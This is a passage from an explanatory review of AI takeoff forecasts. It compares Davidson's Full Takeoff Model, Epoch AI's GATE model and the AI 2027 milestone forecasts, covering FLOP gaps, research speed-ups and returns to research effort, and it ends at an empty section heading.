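The run with lower requirements tests this input by using a median of about 10^31 FLOP for AGI instead of 10^36. The median year of full automation moves ten years earlier, from 2043 to 2033. The median takeoff shortens by only 1.2 years, from 2.9 to 1.7, though that is still a cut of about 40 percent.

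The history of game-playing programs gives some reason to doubt that AI could cross the human range so quickly. AI Impacts found that programs took decades to do so in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson replies that those decades include progress through amateur levels of play, which nobody pays for, that investment in these programs grew more slowly, and that AI did not help to develop them. He also concedes that the gap may be near the top of his range. These differences could make takeoff faster than progress in games was, but they don't establish that three years is enough. Davidson calls the question very important to investigate further.

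### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

For a given amount of effective compute needed to train AGI, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and the gap is 2 orders of magnitude, AI can do 20 percent of tasks at 10^34 FLOP. If the gap is 6 orders of magnitude, AI reaches that level at 10^30 FLOP, so it starts helping with research much earlier.

Suppose the largest training run stands at 10^28 effective FLOP, people can add half an OOM a year, and AI doubles that rate once it reaches the 20 percent mark. With the narrow gap, the 6 OOMs before the mark take 12 years and the 2 OOMs after it take two, so takeoff lasts two years and AGI arrives after 14. With the wide gap, the 2 OOMs before the mark take four years and the 6 after it take six, so takeoff lasts six years but AGI arrives after only ten.

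A slower takeoff goes with an earlier AGI only among scenarios with the same training requirements for AGI. In the Monte Carlo results, those requirements vary from run to run. When they are low, AGI comes early and the gap is usually narrow as well, so early AGI tends to go with fast takeoff.

For AGI to come late and takeoff to be gradual, AGI would have to be very hard to train. Davidson says that avoiding AGI until after 2060 would probably require both very high training requirements and a narrow gap. A wide gap would let weaker AI start adding trillions of dollars to the economy and helping with research long before then.

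### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that capability improves smoothly as effective compute grows. If progress comes in jumps, AI could cross even a wide gap very quickly. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing, but he tentatively estimates about a 6 percent chance of a jump near human level that equals more than ten years of earlier progress. This is the main reason his probability of a takeoff in less than a year is about 10 percentage points higher than the Monte Carlo result.

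Takeoff will be slower if the missing data and training environments take a long time to build, and could be faster if developers can expand them quickly. Davidson notes that, unlike computing power and software, the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, so his methods may not apply to it.

In the model, AI also starts work as soon as it is capable and there are chips to run it. Delays in using AI for research would slow takeoff. But if companies take longer to adopt weak systems than strong ones, more of the speed-up comes late in the interval, which would shorten the interval. Davidson expects the slowing effect to be larger for capabilities.

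The model also assumes that people switch tasks without delay and that nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson says this makes sense for a coding assistant that speeds up part of a job, but not for AI that takes over a whole occupation, such as trucking. Adding delays would lengthen takeoff, though he expects the effect to be small because AI is unlikely to replace an entire job within AI research all at once.

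Because of these frictions and the work of gathering data, he expects takeoff to generally last about 30 percent longer than the model predicts. This raises his median, but the chance of a sudden jump lowers it, so his median stays at 3 years with a wider range around it.

The model also doesn't calculate whether firms would profit from investing more in AI. Instead, it raises their investment at wake-up by an amount Davidson picked. Takeoff would be slower if firms responded more cautiously, and faster if they made a large one-off increase in spending. Davidson's personal forecast accounts for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as companies holding back new systems for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

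## How later models and critics treated the gap, 2023 to 2025

Davidson's effective FLOP gap runs from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks, but in his simulation it also determines how hard the tasks below 20 percent are. The Full Takeoff Model's code divides the gap into seven equal steps, measured in orders of magnitude, and continues below the 20 percent mark in steps of the same size. AI can do 5 percent of tasks at two and a half steps below the mark, and it can do its first tasks at three and a half steps below. A wider gap makes the steps larger and the first tasks easier.

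Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much training compute as Davidson thought, but learns nothing new about the rest. The requirement for AGI rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, and the gap widens from 4 orders of magnitude to 7. Automating 20 percent of tasks still takes 10^32 FLOP, but automating 5 percent takes about 10^29.5 instead of 10^30.6. Investors in the simulation therefore recognize the value of AI about two and a half years earlier, even though the evidence concerned only the hardest tasks.

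One remedy is to set the early marks at fixed fractions of the 20 percent requirement, so that the gap no longer affects them. With a 7-OOM gap, this lengthens takeoff from about 8.6 years to 11. With almost no gap, it adds about a tenth of a year to a takeoff of nine months. Davidson defends letting the gap affect the early marks by arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable tendency to assume, but it doesn't justify a strict proportion. He also expects the distance from 1 to 20 percent to be at least roughly as large as that from 20 to 100, whereas the code makes it less than half as large.

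### Inputs that may change together

Davidson's finding that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner comes from widening the gap while holding every other input fixed. But whatever widens the gap may change other inputs too. If some tasks are especially hard to automate, AI may also be a poor substitute for the people who still do them.

In Davidson's model, takeoff becomes slower and AGI arrives later if three assumptions change together, even though AGI still takes 10^36 FLOP to train. The gap widens to 7 OOMs, substitution weakens so that automating half of all research tasks speeds up research by at most 3.5 times instead of 8, and letting the AI think for longer can no longer make up for a smaller training run. Davidson's finding therefore describes the effect of a wider gap alone, and doesn't show that a world with a slow takeoff is likely to have early AGI.

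Davidson also concludes that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. He argues that AI was already improving fast and would improve faster after the 20 percent mark, so a further ten years would imply that AGI was far harder to build. This argument assumes the disputed point, that more effective compute would keep making new tasks possible. A shortage of data could make takeoff long even if AGI did not require much compute. AI might master the easy tasks and then stall on the rest for lack of good examples, and disappointed investors might withdraw. The model includes neither the data shortage nor the loss of investment.

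A better simulation could correct all these faults, but new kinds of work that appear during takeoff are a problem for the definition itself. Davidson suggests counting new tasks in the training requirement for AGI. But the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, so a forecaster would have to guess the length of takeoff before entering the inputs used to calculate it.

### GATE and the FLOP gap fraction

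Epoch AI released a model of its own in March 2025. Its paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which simulates AI development and the world economy together. It keeps Davidson's assumption that AI can do a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises, but it expresses the gap as a fraction of the whole distance to full automation:

FLOP gap fraction = OOMs from 20 to 100 percent automation / OOMs from the first training run to 100 percent automation

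The first training run is the largest at the start of the simulation in 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Full automation takes 10^36.5, so the whole distance is about 11 OOMs. The paper's table of parameters gives a default fraction of 0.55. A heading elsewhere in the paper gives 0.52, but the calculation beneath it also arrives at 0.55. That calculation assumes that AI could automate a substantial amount of work after another decade of growth at current rates. A decade would add 5 OOMs, leaving 6 of the 11 still to cross:

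0.55 × 11 OOMs ≈ 6 OOMs

The paper considers fractions from 0.4 to 0.8, which correspond to gaps of roughly 4.4 to 8.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Even the narrowest of these is slightly wider than Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs.

The two gaps don't start at quite the same point, however. The formula refers to 20 percent, but the function used in the simulation starts to rise from 10 percent, the share of tasks that GATE treats as already automated in 2025. AI reaches 20 percent a ninth of the way from there to full automation, which leaves about 5.3 OOMs. The 10 percent comes partly from the model, as the share that would account for world spending on computing by the 2000s, and it agrees with a separate estimate of how far automation changed work between 1987 and 2017. Davidson's estimate for 2023 was less than 1 percent. GATE also includes physical labour among its tasks, so its 20 percent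 is a different milestone from his.

An advantage of using a fraction is that any value below 1 puts the 20 percent mark beyond the largest existing training run, so the model cannot imply that AI has already passed it. Davidson had to discard many combinations of inputs for that kind of reason. But the fraction's meaning depends on the starting date. If the largest training run grows a hundredfold, the remaining distance falls from 11 OOMs to 9, and a fraction of 0.55 then means a gap of 5 OOMs instead of 6, although no task has become easier. Anyone who updates the starting point has to recalculate the fraction.

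### Why takeoff in GATE is less abrupt

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up software progress by taking over research tasks. GATE doesn't track who does the research. Progress depends on how much money goes into it:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × efficiency^(−0.32) × research spending^0.14

By default, software efficiency in GATE initially grows 70 percent a year on spending of $5 billion. The negative exponent means further improvements become harder to find. GATE also puts a ceiling on software efficiency, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude remaining below it. The ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level in the parameter table but 100,000 times in the text.

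Suppose software has become 100 times more efficient and the ceiling is 10,000 times. If spending hasn't changed, efficiency growth has fallen from 70 percent a year to about 8 percent. Restoring it to 70 percent would take about five million times the original spending, or more than 200 times the output of the world economy.

The evidence in the paper only partly supports the choice of such a low ceiling. Comparing AGI's training requirement with the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, as Davidson did, suggests room for about 12 OOMs of improvement. A rough calculation for image recognition suggests 10. GATE's default is closer to a third estimate, that the 4 OOMs of progress since 2014 could happen again. The paper calls the parameter highly speculative, but even the top of its range is only 8 OOMs.

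Software can therefore cover at most 4 or 5 of the 11 OOMs to full automation by default. Letting AI think for longer can supply up to 2.5 more, and the rest must come from more and better chips. Chip production can't expand suddenly either, because the model makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive. Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software efficiency could rise by several OOMs in a year only if the economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without much more hardware or economic growth, is not possible in GATE.

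Investment also comes earlier in GATE than in Davidson's model. Davidson's model applies a preset increase at wake-up, whereas GATE calculates how much an ideal planner, who foresees the value of full automation from the start, would invest to maximise people's consumption over time. Potlogea and Ho report that this planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Much of the surge in spending therefore comes before the 20 percent mark, which leaves less of it to shorten the gap. Actual investment in 2025 was far lower, so this part of the model is a poor guide to dates.

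Epoch AI's launch announcement for its *GATE* model (2025) gives no interval from 20 to 100 percent automation, but it describes the economic gains as arriving over roughly a decade as AI automates more tasks. That suggests a longer takeoff than Davidson's three years. Epoch AI says in the documentation that the model's outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts.

Slower progress in AI can still have a fast economic effect. In GATE's default simulation, Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. If takeoff were defined as ending when growth reached 20 percent, it would end in GATE soon after the task-based interval began.

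The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, objected that its assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance in speed or quality. He ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He had spent only about three hours on the review and was unsure whether different settings could reproduce his view. Judging by the software equation, they probably couldn't without absurd economic growth, because a better AI researcher helps in GATE only by making more money available for research. GATE's assumptions rule out an explosion in software, so its gradual takeoff isn't evidence against one.

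### Whether AI research comes first

Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and Matthew Barnett, who worked on it, similarly argue that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from automating AI research. They also argue that this broader automation may come first.

If they are right, an interval that starts with the automation of AI research could miss much of the change. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks in 2028, takes over coding in AI research in 2034, and can do everything in 2036. Davidson's interval lasts eight years, but one that starts with coding lasts two. Automating research early can also shorten most of Davidson's interval, while automating it late leaves progress dependent for longer on human researchers and on money earned elsewhere.

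The AI 2027 forecasters, whose interval starts with a superhuman coder, deny that their model assumes a software explosion. They reply that a substantial share of their simulations contain none, and that their 90th-percentile date for superintelligence falls after 2100. Sceptics can also enter their own estimates. These points answer the charge that the model makes a fast takeoff inevitable, but not the argument about which work AI will automate first. In a later AI Futures Project post, Lifland accepts that leaving out chip production and the wider economy matters. He expects automation in those areas to take longer to have an effect than automated software research, but thinks it might make a substantial difference within a year. He thinks including it would make takeoff faster.

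### Running the Full Takeoff Model again

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median AGI date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years. Effective compute has since grown much faster than the roughly 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's interactive model. By early 2025, Epoch AI's data implied growth of about 12-fold a year. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives AGI medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data. GATE's median settings give 2034.

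A rerun from early 2025 separates the effect of faster growth from the effect of a lower estimate of what AGI requires. The lower estimate is based on a judgement that the best AI of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. With Davidson's spacing of tasks, full automation then requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

| Inputs | Full automation |
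|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower AGI requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The rerun implies a shorter takeoff. With the original inputs, AI passes the 20 percent mark in 2036 and reaches full automation about four years later. With both changes, it passes the mark in 2026 and reaches full automation in late 2028, between two and three years later. The gap is still about 4 OOMs wide, but AI crosses it faster. Even without help from AI, 12-fold annual growth would cross 4 OOMs in under four years, compared with ten years at the original rate.

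The interval shortens much less than the date moves, because AI's contribution to research had already made the original crossing fast. The rerun is also a single run with no range, and the 2.5 percent is a judgement about AI research alone. If AI could do a smaller share of tasks in the whole economy, as Davidson would expect, full automation would need more compute than the rerun assumes and would come later. The interval would lengthen only if the gap were wider or growth in effective compute slowed before AI had crossed it.

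## April 2025: from superhuman coder to superintelligence

Davidson measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, and his interval ends at 100 percent, so his measure can't distinguish AI that matches the best human scientists from AI that far surpasses them. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to forecast the period after AI reaches 100 percent, so in April 2025 they replaced the share of tasks with a series of milestones. The series starts with a superhuman coder, continues through two levels of AI research ability and ends with artificial superintelligence. Their median forecast for the whole interval is about one year.

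The forecast supports AI 2027, a fictional account of how a company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland built their milestones around AI research because progress there feeds back into AI development fastest. A company can use a better algorithm to train its next AI almost at once, but a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. They expect AI to improve at other work too, with varying delays. They are wary of using equations fitted to past data to predict when AI will gain new kinds of abilities, though they see their method as adding to such models rather than replacing them.

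### The four milestones

A company has a superhuman coder (SC) when 5 percent of its computing power can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and those agents on average finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best coder would need. Together, the agents must also match other top coders with different specialities. Coding here includes setting up, running and monitoring experiments, but not deciding which experiments to run.

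Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to have computing power equal to about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. They calculate that 5 percent of this could do the work of 50,000 agents at the required speed, about 30 times the number of researchers they expect the company to have. They chose 5 percent because it is roughly the share they expect AI companies to use for automated research by then. The speed requirement excludes time spent waiting for experiments to finish. They also count the researchers the company would have had without automation, so a company can't reach the milestone by firing its staff.

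A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same requirements as a superhuman coder (SC), but for the best human researcher's whole job. It also needs research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An SC can't arrive after an SAR, because coding is part of the job, but the two can arrive together if coding is the last skill that AI masters.

The remaining milestones are defined relative to the gap in skill between the best and the median human. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must then surpass the best researcher by twice that gap on a log scale, which is a factor of 4 × 4 = 16. It must also meet the requirements for speed and copies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must surpass the best professional by the same kind of margin at every cognitive task. SIAR is compared with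 the researchers at one company, and ASI with everyone in the field.

This scale gives "vastly better than humans" a definite size, but that size depends on the gap between the best and median researchers, which is hard to measure. If the best researcher's work were worth only twice the median's, an SIAR would have to be 4 times as good as the best researcher instead of 16.

### From human-only time to calendar time

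Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need for each step without AI (the human-only time). They put the AI R&D speed-up at 5 for SC, 25 for SAR, 250 for SIAR and 2,000 for ASI. Between milestones, their simulation raises the speed-up exponentially, multiplying it by the same factor for each equal stretch of human-only progress. Halfway from SC to SAR, the speed-up is therefore about 11, the square root of 5 × 25.

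If H is the human-only time and a and b are the speed-ups at the start and end of a step, adding up the time spent on each stretch gives:

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from SC to SAR, where people would need four years, this is:

4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = 4 × 0.16 / 1.61 ≈ 0.40 years

| Step | Human-only years | Speed-up | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
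|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula gives a slightly higher figure for SC to SAR because it leaves out a 15 percent chance that the first SC is already an SAR. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4 and the calendar time to 0.34 years, which rounds to the published figure. Each step would take people about five times as long as the one before, but it takes less calendar time with AI because the speed-up grows by an even larger factor. In total, AI takes about ten months to do work that would take people 118 years.

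In an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that dividing human-only time by a speed-up works because the speed-up compares people with AI at the same stage of research. In their separate forecast of when SC would arrive, he and his colleagues had mistakenly assumed that a speed-up of 2 would double the rate of software progress indefinitely, even though each further improvement would be harder to find.

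Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025) also report an interpolation error in that companion forecast, *Timelines Forecast*. Their code gave a speed-up of 3.06 at a midpoint where they had intended 1.87, which moved the model's median date for SC by about nine months. The same error would hardly matter after SC, because the two ways of interpolating between speed-ups of 5 and 25 give midpoints of 11.2 and 10.8.

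### Why the medians do not add up to a year

The three published medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is 13 months after SC. Lifland explains in the interview with Filan that the medians can't simply be added because the time for each step has a long tail of high values.

Suppose two steps are each equally likely to take 1, 4 or 12 months. Each has a median of 4 months, so the medians add up to 8. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 5, 5, 8, 13, 13, 16, 16 and 24 months, so the median total is 13. The total is short only if both steps go quickly.

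The dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland publish show the same effect. All of them assume that SC arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Median date | 80 percent interval | Date in the AI 2027 story |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The interval for ASI runs from three months to more than 70 years after SC, so "about one year" on its own leaves out most of the forecast. The published upper end of the range for SAR to SIAR, 56 years, seems to be a misprint. It doesn't fit with a one-in-ten chance that SIAR arrives after 2034, and the formula gives about 6 years.

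### How long people would need

In the interview with Filan, Lifland calls the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. He and Kokotajlo surveyed researchers about the speed-ups, but mostly relied on their own judgement for the human-only times.

For SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what the first SC might lack:

| What AI needs to become an SAR | Probability | Human-only time |
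|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| New training environments that need no more compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

The chance of zero reflects how badly people have predicted which skills would be hard to automate. A great scientist may also differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge, in which case an AI with the engineer's skills might need little more. If it does need more, a company could build training environments in which the AI manages a team of coders, tries to replicate a paper, or predicts the result of an experiment. Grading such work is much harder than checking whether a program passes its tests, and might require a new training method. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI researchers would overcome such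 an obstacle in years rather than decades, because they overcame many similar ones in the past decade.

For the cases other than zero, they give a median of four years and an 80 percent interval of 1.5 to 10 years, but later in the same document they give the upper end as 20 years. Using 20 years would raise the slow end of this step from about one calendar year to two.

This step also depends on how much taste the first SC has. The takeoff forecast assumes that its taste would be at about the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. In the companion forecast by Lifland and colleagues, Lifland and Jurkovic expect it to be at least as good as the median researcher's, which would leave less to learn.

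The 19 years from SAR to SIAR come from a rule about diminishing returns, similar to one Davidson used. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by a fixed amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people will have put in about 10 years of research, measured at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the median researcher at the company. They guess that people would need another 5 years to get from there to an SAR, which would bring the total to 15 years, an increase by a factor of 1.5.

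By definition, the distance from SAR to SIAR is twice the distance from the median researcher to SAR. The total must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

The rule greatly magnifies any error in the guess of 5 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for that guess is 1 to 25 years. If the value is 1 year, people need 2.3 years to get from SAR to SIAR, and if it is 25, they need nearly 400. Uncertainty in this guess accounts for almost all of the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

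Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same rule to ASI. An SIAR would need somewhat less than another jump of the same size to surpass its whole field by as much as it surpasses one company's staff, and about half a jump more to extend its ability to all other cognitive work. They estimate 1.5 jumps in total, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. The simulation converts this to 95 years, with an 80 percent interval of 2.4 to a million years, though they think the upper end is probably too high.

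The idea of human-only time also becomes doubtful at this level of capability. They note that superhuman AI might make discoveries that people could never make, which would imply an infinite speed-up. The human-only time would also be infinite, and dividing one infinity by another gives no date. They say they aren't sure how to handle this.

### How much AI would speed up research

Waiting for experiments limits what faster coding can achieve, so Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how a company with an SC could use this speed to get more out of its chips. They suppose that today, a team given all of the company's chips instead of a fifth would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, a team given all the chips could start its next experiment almost immediately and go about 5 times as fast.

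They estimate that this freedom to concentrate on the best project would speed up overall research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste would each multiply the speedup by 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. Identical copies share blind spots, which might reduce the speedup by up to a fifth. They multiply these guesses to get 5.8 and settle on 5.

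A similar list for an SAR gives a speed-up of 417, which they reject as too high. They acknowledge that this is also a reason to suspect that 5 is too high for an SC.

They base the figure of 25 for an SAR on surveys instead. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 for research taste alone. The forecasters had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. A real company already has some excellent people, so they assume that raising everyone to the best researcher's level would bring half of the 6.25-fold gain on a log scale, a factor of 2.5.

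One way to reach the SAR figure starts by assuming that every researcher works 30 times faster, which leaves each with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the usual compute would slow research to 60 percent of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40 percent for leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22 percent for a thirtieth. (Their formula gives 26 percent.) Research would then go 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by roughly a half for lost diversity, which brings the total speedup to 26 times.

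The other way uses Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The five thought AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland take 5 as the central answer. They double it because the question covered progress from additional computing power as well as from software, then multiply by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher, which gives about 24.

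The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor, both figures would be about 10. Forethought also warns that it found its five researchers through its own professional networks, and that they probably best represent people who expect fast progress.

To estimate the speedup from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland use the survey's figure for research taste. Two jumps, each making research 3.25 times faster, multiply the speedup by about 10, from 25 to 250. They guess that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would multiply it by a further 8.

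The simulation uses a fixed value for each of the four speed-ups, so its intervals, though very wide, leave out the uncertainty in those values. The estimation method that gives a speed-up of 26 for an SAR has a 90 percent range of 8 to 139. If the speed-up were 8 and the later ones fell in proportion, the three steps in the table would take about two years instead of ten months. If it were 139, they would take about four months.

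### The slower FutureSearch estimates

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. These forecasters expected the step from SC to SAR to take 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's median, with a range of zero to 2.1 years. Three of them estimated the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined estimate was one year, more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's, with a range of 0.1 to 2.1 years.

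For SAR to SIAR, however, the FutureSearch forecasters thought people alone would need only 11.5 years, compared with 19 in the main forecast. Dividing 11.5 years by one year implies an average speed-up of about 12, while the main forecast implies about 64. Dividing medians from three people gives only a rough estimate, but the disagreement appears to be about how much AI would help rather than how much research remains. FutureSearch also gave less weight to a very slow takeoff, with an upper end of about two years for this step, compared with about six in the main forecast.

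FutureSearch's published reasons mostly concern the start of the interval. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz explains why FutureSearch's median for SC was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. By April 2026, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) had moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031. One of Schwarz's reasons would also apply to the later steps. Schwarz finds it hard to imagine developers taking much less than six months to build an AI that can do a task that takes a person six months, if people need that long to produce the training data or check the results. Research projects take longer to check than most programs do, so this could slow the step to SAR in particular.

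### Amdahl's law and the choice of experiments

Slow tasks limit how much research as a whole can speed up, an example of Amdahl's law from computing. Critics conclude that if researchers spend a tenth of their time on something AI can't speed up, such as gathering data from people, research can go at most ten times as fast, which would rule out speed-ups of 25 or 250.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better researchers not only work faster but also need fewer experiments. Suppose half of all research time is spent running experiments, and AI can't shorten any of them. If AI chooses experiments so well that a company needs only a tenth as many to make the same discovery, the time spent running them also falls to a tenth.

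The reply shows that the law sets no fixed ceiling, but it depends on AI becoming far better than people at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better at this than the best people. Their main reason is that the gap between good and excellent researchers is large and shows no sign of levelling off at the top. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed with one another. One thought many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, so AI might gain a lot by finding more of those.

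According to the formula, the three steps would take about five years if the speed-up rose to 25 and stayed there. If it stopped rising at 250, they would take about 13 months, only three months longer than in the table. A takeoff of about a year therefore requires AI to become a much better researcher than any person, but it doesn't require the enormous speed-ups that AI 2027 describes for later years.

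### Compute as the main driver

A related objection is that most progress in AI comes from computing power rather than clever research. Larger training runs may matter more than better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes large experiments. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that sceptics can accept that smarter researchers might use the same chips more efficiently, and still argue that the intelligence explosion can't begin until AI is already smarter than human researchers.

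Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that compute matters, and their estimates already include a heavy penalty for its scarcity. They reply that companies pay their best researchers very high salaries, that AI has kept improving at a fixed computing cost, and that their survey found a large gain from better researchers without more chips. The salaries are the most independent evidence of the three, but they show only that excellent people are worth a lot at today's ratio of people to chips.

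Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by imagining three companies that have the same total amount of computing power to use:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | nobody above the median | the usual mixture | all world-class |

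The hypothetical AutomatedCorp has a year of calendar time and AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so he expects it to speed up research at least tenfold too, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at just the level companies have now.

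One possible explanation is that companies already balance what they spend on staff and chips. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, while a farm with a hundred times as much would gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because researchers now use over 10 million times as much compute as in 2012 and labour is still useful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) objected that the scarce resource is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current systems, which hasn't grown in the same way. A researcher interviewed by Forethought also described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The thought experiment makes a 20-fold speed-up easier to believe, but it can't replace a test in which a company varies its staff and its chips separately.

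### Returns to research effort

Even a large initial speed-up could fade if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough. Forecasters describe this with r, the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The AI Futures Project later calculated that in the April 2025 forecast, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If one doubling took three months, the next would take about two, and even infinitely many doublings would take only about ten months in total. In reality, the doublings would stop at some limit to how good software can be.

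The forecast implies that r is about 4, but nobody measured this. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would need 5 more years, on top of the 10 already spent, to get from an AI that matches the median researcher to an SAR. Going from 10 years of effort to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling. They took the resulting gain in research speed to be about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is about 4. Davidson's best guess for r in 2022 was 2, which he later lowered to 1.2. Erdil and Barnett put it near or below 1.

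Running the same calculation backwards shows what the disagreement means for the step from SAR to SIAR, if the speed-ups stay at 25 and 250:

| r | Human-only years, median researcher to SAR | Human-only years, SAR to SIAR | Calendar years, SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 89 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 28 | about 520 | 8 |

With Davidson's later value, this step alone takes eight years instead of about four months. The comparison is rough because he measures the value of AI labour in different units. He still expected fast progress by ordinary standards. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the work in which he used 1.2 gave a 50 percent chance that fully automating AI research would produce three years of normal progress in one year.

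They defend a higher value by arguing that Davidson measures software progress in the wrong direction. He mainly looks at how much less compute the algorithms of 2025 need to match the AI of 2015. The gain might be far larger if measured by how much more compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the AI of 2025. Some old methods might never match it, just as Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would never play as well as the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think this is too little.

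The argument gives a good reason to expect r to be higher than efficiency data alone suggest, but it doesn't establish how much higher. The value of 4 still depends on the guess of five years. In December 2025, AI Futures Project described r as "crudely estimated" and replaced this part of its method with an estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste. The median takeoff it arrived at was slower.

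## December 2025 to August 2026: redefined milestones and slower forecasts

In December 2025, AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which measures takeoff from a lower level of ability than AI 2027 did and adds a milestone before artificial superintelligence (ASI). It also forecasts a slower takeoff. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the time from superhuman coder (SC) to ASI was about a year. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives a 26 percent chance that AI gets from the new starting point to ASI within about a year.

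### New tests for each milestone

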